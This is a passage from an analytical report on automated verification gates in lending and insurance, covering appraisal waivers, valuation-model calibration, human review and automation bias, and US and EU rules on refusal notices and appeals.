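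Recently altered homes are the least protected. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both exclude renovation loans, but an owner who paid cash to combine two bedrooms last year can apply for an ordinary refinance. DU may still find the earlier appraisal, which shows the old floor plan. The lender must order a new appraisal if it believes later events warrant one, but this helps only if the lender knows about the work. ACE has the same gap for a home's condition. If the lender hasn't heard about a leaking roof, Freddie Mac accepts the loan without checking the roof and gives up its remedies over the home's value, condition and marketability.

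Both companies offer a middle option in which someone visits the home but nobody appraises it. Under Fannie Mae's *B4-1.4-11, Value Acceptance + Property Data* (2025), a trained data collector goes through the interior and exterior, takes photographs, draws a floor plan and reports any structural problems. That would catch the missing bedroom and perhaps the roof. Some evidence suggests that such visits work. Freddie Mac (2026) reports that in a test, hybrid appraisals, in which appraisers work from a property data report, were about twice as likely as traditional appraisals to identify and report a home's condition correctly. Freddie Mac does not give the underlying rates, but the comparison suggests that traditional appraisals are fallible too.

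Fannie Mae also forbids lenders to "adversely select" among its offers. Suppose a lender took the waiver whenever it suspected a price was too high, and ordered an appraisal otherwise. The homes with waivers would be overpriced more often than the homes on which Fannie Mae tested its rule, and exchangeability would fail even though the software and the housing market had not changed.

Pressure on the appraisal side could change the mix as well. A new appraisal format became mandatory for both companies' loans on November 2, 2026, according to Mortgage Professional's *UAD 3.6 is here* (2026). Two months earlier, McNamara (2026), in *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch*, reported that some lenders were counting on waivers to avoid higher fees and delays as the number of appraisers shrank. (Fannie Mae has a separate policy supplement for lenders that use the new format,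 so some details of its waiver rules may differ for them.)

### The federal rule on valuation models

A US rule on automated valuation models took effect on October 1, 2025. It covers any computerized model that mortgage originators and secondary market issuers use to value a consumer's main home, according to Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025). When institutions use these models for certain credit or securitization decisions, they must have policies and controls that meet five standards. As set out in Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), these are to:

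- give good reason to trust the models' estimates
- guard against tampering with the data
- try to prevent conflicts of interest
- test and review randomly chosen valuations
- obey the laws against discrimination

The standards set no numerical limit on error. Random tests of valuations, like random audits of blocked submissions, include few cases of any rare kind. If a lender tests 200 valuations and 5% of its homes are remote, the sample will include about ten remote homes. If four of those ten valuations are badly wrong, the true rate of badly wrong valuations for remote homes could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

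### Apartments in Oslo

*Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues, 2023) examines how a model's errors vary within one city, using 26,362 apartment sales in Oslo from 2016 and 2017. The data came from Eiendomsverdi, a Norwegian financial technology company where Hjort works. In an earlier version of the study, a model made of boosted decision trees came within 10% of the sale price for 61% of the apartments and within 20% for 90%.

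The researchers aimed for 90% interval coverage and compared four ways to calibrate the ranges.

| Method | Past errors that set the range |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | All of Oslo, counted equally |
| By district | Only the apartment's own city district |
| Spatial weighting | All of Oslo, with nearby sales counted more |
| Nearest neighbors | Only sales within a fixed distance |

The earlier version used a fixed distance of one kilometer, and the spatial weight fell to half at about 800 meters. By the same formula, a sale 1,600 meters away would count about 6% as much as one next door.

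With the standard method, interval coverage was close to 90% for the city as a whole, but below 90% in the western districts and above it in the eastern ones. This was largely because of prices, which averaged more than 5 million kroner in the northwest and about 3 million further east. The model's errors, measured in kroner, were larger in the west, but the standard method gave every apartment an interval of the same width. Dividing each error by the predicted price gave expensive apartments wider intervals, which reduced the difference in coverage but did not remove it.

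All three local methods brought the districts much closer to 90%, even with the plain error in kroner. Hjort and colleagues present the district results as maps and charts, without a figure for each district, so the size of the improvement is hard to quantify. Some variation would remain even with perfect calibration, because the test set is a third of the sales, or about 590 in each of the 15 districts, and chance alone would often move a district's result by a point or more.

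Calibration by district can't correct differences inside a district. The researchers simulated prices whose unpredictability changed over short distances and then measured interval coverage on a fine grid instead of by district. Spatial weighting and nearest neighbors did best in this test, and calibration by district did less well. The data had no sales in the city center, so no method could be tested there.

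A home can also be unusual in ways other than location, such as size. More than 90% of the apartments were 100 square meters or smaller, but the largest was 343 square meters. Spatial weighting would base its range mostly on errors for its smaller neighbors. The data also record no balcony or elevator where that information was missing, and they list a highest floor of 99, though no building in the city is nearly that tall. The study included no detached houses, so it can't show how the methods work on farms or manufactured homes. Because the researchers split the sales at random, the calibration and test sales came from the same two years. The study therefore didn't test how the methods handle changes in the market.

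### When the market moves

Suppose the lender's model values a home at $400,000, give or take $60,000, and prices then fall 8% before the sale. If errors follow a bell curve, the share of homes that sell within the predicted range drops from 90% to about 77%, and nearly all the misses sell below the low end. A lender with thousands of such loans can't count on the errors canceling out, because the price drop shifts them all in the same direction.

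Zillow, a US property-listings company, had a version of this problem. It bought homes, renovated them and resold them months later, so it had to predict future prices as well as current ones. In November 2021 it announced that it would end this business, and wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices.

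The forecasts were clearly part of the problem, but a crash does not explain their errors, because US home prices were still rising in 2021. Management had also chosen to buy very quickly. A few weeks earlier, Zillow had paused new purchases, citing a backlog of renovations, and every month of delay made its forecasts harder and its costs higher. Sellers probably added to the errors. An owner is more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, so the homes a company buys are worse than the homes it made offers on, even if its offers are right on average. The $304 million therefore measures the combined result of the forecasts, the pace of buying and the choices of sellers, rather than the model's error alone.

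Calibration can adapt to a moving market by giving older sales less weight. Hjort and colleagues describe a result that limits how far interval coverage can then fall below its target. The limit depends on how much each past sale differs statistically from the new one, and heavily weighted sales matter most. Recent sales should differ less, so favoring them should tighten the limit. But an owner can't measure these differences directly, and a calibration set that relies on the last two months has far fewer sales, possibly none for remote homes.

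### Does OCBC's gate refer new templates?

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their gate's layout channel adds little when a document has a new template, but they say such documents are sent to human review "rather than mis-approved". If that is right, the gate avoids the hidden-group problem, at least for templates.

The error cap does not establish that the gate is reliable on new templates. The gate has a separate cap for each type of field, such as due dates, but not for new templates. Suppose 2% of the approved due dates come from new templates and every one of them is wrong. If 8% of the others are wrong, the overall error rate is 9.8%, and the 10% cap holds. Jin and colleagues argue that new templates are rare in a bank's work, but errors in a rare group have little effect on the average.

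One sentence in the paper says that the measure of template familiarity also determines the "calibration regime", which could mean separate thresholds for familiar and unfamiliar templates. Calibrating by group in this way would support the claim. But the gate the paper goes on to describe compares each score with a threshold set by field type and has no separate step for familiarity.

The experiments don't settle the question either. Jin and colleagues split the data by document rather than by template, so invoices with the same layout could appear in both training and testing. They sorted the real invoices by how often the template recurred in the training collection, but they report no separate results for invoices with rare templates.

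The best evidence for the claim is that a low count of similar documents reduced a field's score in the fitted model, but the reduced score may not fall below the threshold. On a new template, the layout channel falls back on the field's usual position across all documents. A wrong date could therefore still score high if it sits where dates usually go, the print is sharp, and both vision-language models return it.

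The familiarity measures may also miss some new templates. The gate always retrieves the 50 closest layouts, gives each a similarity w, and computes an effective number of neighbors:

effective neighbors = (sum of w)² ÷ (sum of w²)

The result is 50 for a page whose 50 matches all have a similarity of 0.95. It is also 50 for a second page whose 50 matches all have a similarity of 0.2, because (50 × 0.2)² ÷ (50 × 0.04) = 50. The formula measures how evenly the similarities are spread, not how high they are, and the paper describes no cut-off that would drop poor matches first. The gate records the highest similarity separately, so the model could still learn to treat the second page as less reliable if its training data included enough pages like it.

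Each document enters the index, so the gate also has close matches for a new supplier's template after only a few invoices. Its score may then rise before anyone has checked whether it reads that supplier's invoices correctly. Jin and colleagues note that banks must check samples of processed documents, including automatic approvals, and can use the results to update the model. These checks would help if the samples included enough invoices from new suppliers.

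So the claim is plausible for many new templates but untested. To test it, the bank could exclude all documents from some suppliers from the index, training data and calibration set, then run them through the gate and count the approved fields and the errors among them. Fields from one template tend to fail together, so the test would need many suppliers, not just many fields. In the meantime, the bank could follow the example of Fannie Mae, which requires an earlier appraisal, and refer any document whose similarity to its closest match is below a fixed threshold, regardless of the document's score.

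## Human review, notice and appeal

Most of the remedies so far end with the gate referring a case, such as the passbook, the new bank's statement or the remote house, to a person who is supposed to notice what the software missed. The cost rule for setting thresholds was based on the assumption that this person is always right and available.

### Routing with limited staff

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, drops both assumptions. In his model, the owner looks for the approval threshold with the lowest combined cost of automatic errors, errors that remain after review, and the reviews themselves.

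The threshold must meet two conditions. For each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or account number, the upper confidence limit on the error rate must not exceed a maximum the owner set beforehand. The share of documents referred to staff must also stay within what they can handle. If no threshold meets both conditions, the gate may not approve anything on its own, and the owner may not loosen the threshold after seeing the test results.

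Lonkar also wants owners to record what each review achieved. Suppose a model reads the balance in a passbook. There are four possible results:

- Error caught: the model read $5,200 as $52,000, and the reviewer corrects it.
- Error accepted: the reviewer confirms the $52,000.
- Correct output changed: the model read $5,200 correctly, and the reviewer "corrects" it.
- Ambiguity passed on: the reviewer cannot tell, and sends the page to someone who might.

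An owner who records only that a person looked at the file cannot tell these apart. The paper is theoretical and has no dataset, working system or measurements of real reviewers.

It does include a simple rule for when a review is worth buying. Let q be the probability that the model's output is correct, r the probability that the result is still wrong after review, c the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. Review is cheaper than immediate acceptance when

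q < 1 − r − c ÷ L

If a review costs $20, an error costs $2,000 and reviewers are always right, the approval threshold is 0.99, as before. If 5% of reviewed results are still wrong, the threshold falls to 0.94, so unreliable reviewers are a reason to refer fewer cases.

In practice r depends on the case. Suppose reviewers approve half of the false claims they see and wrongly block 5% of the true ones, with the same costs as in the earlier examples. Approving a claim that is 97% likely to be true costs $60 on average. Reviewing it costs $69: $20 for the review, $30 for false claims that reviewers approve and $19 for true ones they block. The cost rule sent this claim to a reviewer, but with these error rates, approving it without review costs $9 less.

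Review is still worthwhile for an unfamiliar claim that is true only 60% of the time. Approving the claim without review costs $800 on average, while review by the same people costs $432. Perfect reviewers would reduce that to $20, so better reviewing could save up to $412 per claim in the cases where the gate is weakest.

### Too few reviewers

The novelty check in the earlier example flagged 606 of 10,000 submissions. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 150 hours. If 10,000 submissions arrive every week and the staff has 100 hours a week for reviews, they can review only 400, or 4% of submissions, while the check flags about 6%.

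The owner might loosen the threshold so that the check flags only the 400 least familiar submissions. The original check found 121 of the 300 documents of unknown types. If such documents made up the same share of the smaller group, the looser check would find 80 and miss 220, and the gate might approve some of those without scrutiny.

The owner might instead keep the threshold and let cases wait. The queue then grows by 206 cases a week. After nine weeks it holds 1,854, and a new referral waits more than a month. By then the seller may have accepted another offer, or the applicant may have given up, and the lender closes the file as withdrawn or incomplete. The referral has in effect blocked the application, though no person opened the file and the record doesn't link its closure to an unfamiliar document.

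A manager under pressure will probably try a third option, giving each case less time. Reviewers may then miss serious defects, as happened in Los Angeles courts. When a company sues over a debt and the debtor does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check whether its documents meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The law students who found those defects took 14 minutes per case.

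### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. In an experiment similar to asset verification, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices in online used-car listings were reasonable or too high. Each participant judged 16 cars from photographs and specifications, with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time, according to three automotive experts.

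When the advice was wrong, participants followed it 56% of the time if they saw only the overall verdict. If they also saw explanations and separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, they followed it 65% of the time. Participants were right on 62% to 67% of the cars, depending on what they saw, so they did worse than if they had always taken the advice. They overrode correct advice about twice as often as wrong advice. (The study excluded professional dealers and appraisers.)

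People catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted the errors. Participants correctly handled 82% of the errors in digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong table cell, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A lender's reviewers might likewise catch a misread balance far more often than a deposit that breaks the gift rules.

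Participants also made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. An interface that lets reviewers approve with one click but asks them for a written reason when they refuse will probably lead to more approvals.

Experts do only somewhat better than laypeople when the AI is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and members of the public judged tutoring decisions. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. People who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions.

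Other studies found much less automation bias. Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) dropped a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the 7% is not comparable with the 56% for used cars. Under time pressure, these reversals were no more common, but the errors were larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), samples from the US Military Academy and the general public both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that matched their own work.

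### When review works

The default-judgment study gives one of the better results for human review. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and quotes the passages it relied on, then randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They noticed 94% of the cases where the company had asked for too much money, compared with 61% for students without it, though there were only 18 such cases. On most requirements, students with the assistant also did better than the assistant alone.

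The same saving of time would cut the 150 hours of referrals to about 112, still more than the 100 available.

People can also be more accurate than a model on the cases where the model is least confident. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system and paid raters check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by a chatbot. Overall, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The raters' figures come from majority votes, averaging 5.5 ratings per sentence. A lender that had five people review each of its 606 referrals would need about 760 hours.

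*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a later study by a group that again included Jain, found almost no such gain on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. Sending the model's less confident answers to people raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence did not help identify those questions, because it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

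The difference between these two results matters for a gate. Referral helps if the score identifies cases where a person would do better, but the score itself often fails on unfamiliar submissions.

Most of these experiments also gave people the same evidence as the model and asked for a better guess. A lender's reviewer can gather more evidence by calling the savings cooperative or asking the donor of a gift for a letter. Jain and colleagues' raters could search the web, which may partly explain why they did well. So the figures for used cars and emissions tables probably understate what a reviewer can do with a telephone and enough time, and describe fairly well what she can do in four minutes with only the uploaded file.

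### Evidence first, scores hidden, errors planted

Jain and colleagues tested ten ways of helping the raters with the hard sentences. Search results and quoted evidence, shown without a verdict, improved accuracy without making the raters follow the AI when it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Explanations, verdicts and confidence scores made the raters rely too much on the AI. Once the raters had practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help did harm. An owner would therefore have to repeat such a test from time to time.

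For a gate, this suggests showing the reviewer the page, the passages the model used and the results of outside checks, but withholding the verdict and score until she has recorded her own view. The evidence for requiring a judgment first is mixed. According to research summarized in *AI Watchdog* (2026), in one-off decisions it reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. However, three measures of this kind failed in a study where 373 people assessed the risk of psychiatric violence.

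Showing reviewers the score could help. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) learned over repeated trials to correct for an AI's misleading confidence, even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. A reviewer who was told how her cases turned out could learn to do this for ordinary statements, but she could hardly learn it for a kind of document she sees twice a year.

The reviewer is also likely to rely on the gate most when she knows least. In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions and then saw an AI's answers. When the two answers differed, people who were least sure of their own switched 82% of the time, while those who were most sure switched 36% of the time.

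*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 843 participants in which advice cut the share of responses withholding judgment by 30 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 17 points when nothing was at stake and by about 11 when something was. Lonkar's fourth result, passing an ambiguity on, may therefore become rare just when the gate's recommendation has no basis.

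Even a neutral warning can influence the outcome. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) discusses a loan officer who sees a yellow flag on an uncertain prediction. She may follow the prediction anyway, or she may turn down an applicant with a favorable prediction because she dislikes uncertainty. If nothing was found against a claim, an "unfamiliar format" flag should therefore include that fact.

An owner can measure how closely reviewers check referrals by planting known errors among them. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors among AI ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They often doubted an AI rating without changing their own, so an owner should count final decisions as well as doubts.

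It is less clear whether planted errors also make people more careful. Beck and colleagues gave half their participants three wrong suggestions at the start, and these participants were no better at catching later errors. But they do not seem to have been told what they had missed, and that feedback might help. A lender that plants errors should include forged passbooks and disguised loans as well as wrong digits, because reviewers who catch most wrong digits may still miss the other kinds.

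### Learning when to defer

A fixed threshold sends any submission that scores badly to a human reviewer. An alternative is learning to defer, in which the system learns from past cases whether the model or the reviewer should decide each new one. A full version compares the model's likely accuracy with the reviewer's, so it needs past cases that include the model's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer.

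*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a simpler system with three levels. A small language model answers first. If its confidence is too low, a larger model answers instead, and if either model's uncertainty is too high, the question goes to a human expert. The system converts raw confidence into probabilities using 100 examples with known answers, then adjusts its thresholds as it works, weighing errors against computing costs and referrals.

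This also depends on familiar cases. If three documents in every 10,000 are passbooks, a set of 100 examples has a 3% chance of containing even one. The system continues to learn from new cases, but it learns the right answer only when it refers a case to the expert. If it is wrong about passbooks but has high confidence, it keeps deciding them itself and the expert never corrects it. An owner can address this by also referring a small random share of the high-confidence cases, much like the random audits of blocked submissions.

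### What a refused borrower is owed in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a US lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that she did not meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The reasons must be those the lender actually used, whether a person or a model applied them.

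If the application is incomplete, the lender can instead send a notice that lists what is missing and sets a reasonable deadline. If the applicant does not reply in time, the lender has no further duty to notify her. This makes sense when a document is missing, but when the software has missed a balance that is plainly on the page, the same rule lets the application lapse without a refusal.

These rules cover credit, including business credit, but not an insurer that declines to cover a building or a marketplace that rejects a watch. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, however, requires both lenders and insurers that refuse someone because of a consumer report to name the agency that supplied it. That person can then get a free copy and dispute errors. Some vendors of bank-account data are consumer reporting agencies under the Act. Regulation B also entitles applicants for a first-lien mortgage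 on a home to copies of the written valuations, including automated ones. The federal quality rules for automated valuation models do not themselves provide that right.

Public agencies answer to other law. Medicaid applicants, for example, can ask for a hearing.

### European limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

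On December 7, 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. The ruling limits a lender's ability to argue that its vendor only supplies a score and that the lender decides. By the same reasoning, a vendor may be making the decision if its "assets not verified" result leads a lender to refuse almost automatically, though the court has not ruled on asset checks.

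A second case, decided on February 27, 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

Adding a token human reviewer does not exempt a decision from Article 22. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. The experiments are relevant here because a reviewer who nearly always follows the gate may have only formal authority. People also need to know about a decision before they can contest it, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions, notes that they may be unaware of automated decisions about them (EDPS, 2025).

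The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override their output. *Better together*, a legal study of the Act, describes the overseer's task as understanding and responding to anomalies. Another article gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation.

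An experiment suggests that assigning a human overseer will not be enough to prevent discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, reports that human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed advice from a discriminatory system as readily as advice from one designed to be fair.

The table shows which gates each rule reaches.

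| Rule | Asset gates it reaches | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders' gates, for consumers and businesses | In force |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Lenders' and insurers' gates that use consumer reports | In force |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Gates of any kind that make significant decisions about individuals without real human involvement | Applies since May 2018; the Commission proposed new wording in November 2025 |
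| Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 | Consumer lenders' gates, but not mortgages; borrowers can request human intervention and a review | Due to apply from November 20, 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, eligibility for essential public benefits, or risk in life and health insurance | August 2, 2026 as enacted; the Commission proposed a delay to December 2, 2027 at the latest |

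Whether the AI Act's high-risk duties bind a lender in December 2026 depends on whether the delay to those duties became law in time. Even when the duties apply, many asset-verification gates will fall outside them. The high-risk list does not include property insurance or marketplaces. Its entry on creditworthiness excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, and that exclusion could cover a model that looks for forged statements. A tool that only sorts documents may also be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

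### Is "could not be verified" a reason?

In the United States, a lender can often give "unable to verify" as its reason for refusing an applicant. Regulation B's sample refusal form lists "unable to verify income" and "unable to verify employment", and a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But under the regulation, a lender should not tick the closest reason on the form if that was not the reason it used. A lender that ignores references from finance companies, for example, should say "insufficient bank references" instead of "insufficient credit references". By the same reasoning, a lender that refuses an application because it does not accept passbooks should give that as the reason.

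"Could not be verified" can mean that the bank contradicted the claim, that the bank did not reply, or that the software could not read the page. Only the first is evidence against the applicant. In the US, mortgage lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act preserve part of this distinction in their reporting, with separate codes for insufficient cash and unverifiable information. They also report withdrawn and incomplete applications separately from denials, so a count of denials alone would miss applications that lapsed in a queue.

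A gate can treat missing evidence differently from negative evidence. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested this on synthetic answers to job-interview questions. His system rejects a candidate only if it finds a quotation that shows bad practice, so it cannot reject someone merely because an answer is incomplete. It advances a candidate only if every criterion has positive evidence, and otherwise defers. On 216 test answers, the system decided 85% of cases, and 3.8% of those decisions differed from the reference judgments, which AI had helped to write. A plain scoring system decided 71% of cases, and 2.0% of its decisions differed, so separating the two kinds of evidence did not reduce disagreement.

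A reason is sufficient for an applicant if she can act on it. If she is told only "We could not verify your assets," she has to guess what went wrong. A more useful notice would read: "Our software could not read the passbook you sent. We found nothing that contradicts your claim. A letter from the cooperative confirming the balance would be enough, or you can ask for a person to review it."

Lenders have good reason to withhold the clue that exposed a forgery, such as mismatched account numbers, because disclosing it could teach forgers how to get through. That risk is a weak reason to hide the fact that a format was unfamiliar, as long as the alternative is a confirmation that the lender gets directly from the bank, which is harder to fake than a better-looking statement.

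An appeal should also bring in something new, such as a second reviewer who starts from the document and can contact the bank. That reviewer has a real chance of reaching a different answer. If the applicant's file instead goes back through the same gate, or to a reviewer who sees the first decision before the evidence, it will probably be refused again.

Notices are also limited because a lender can report only the reason its gate recorded. If the software loses a balance and records it as missing from the document, the lender will repeat that error to the applicant in good faith. Lenders could send applicants the values that the software read, next to an image of the page. If the image showed a clearly printed balance beside an empty box, both the applicant and any reviewer she showed it to would know what had gone wrong.
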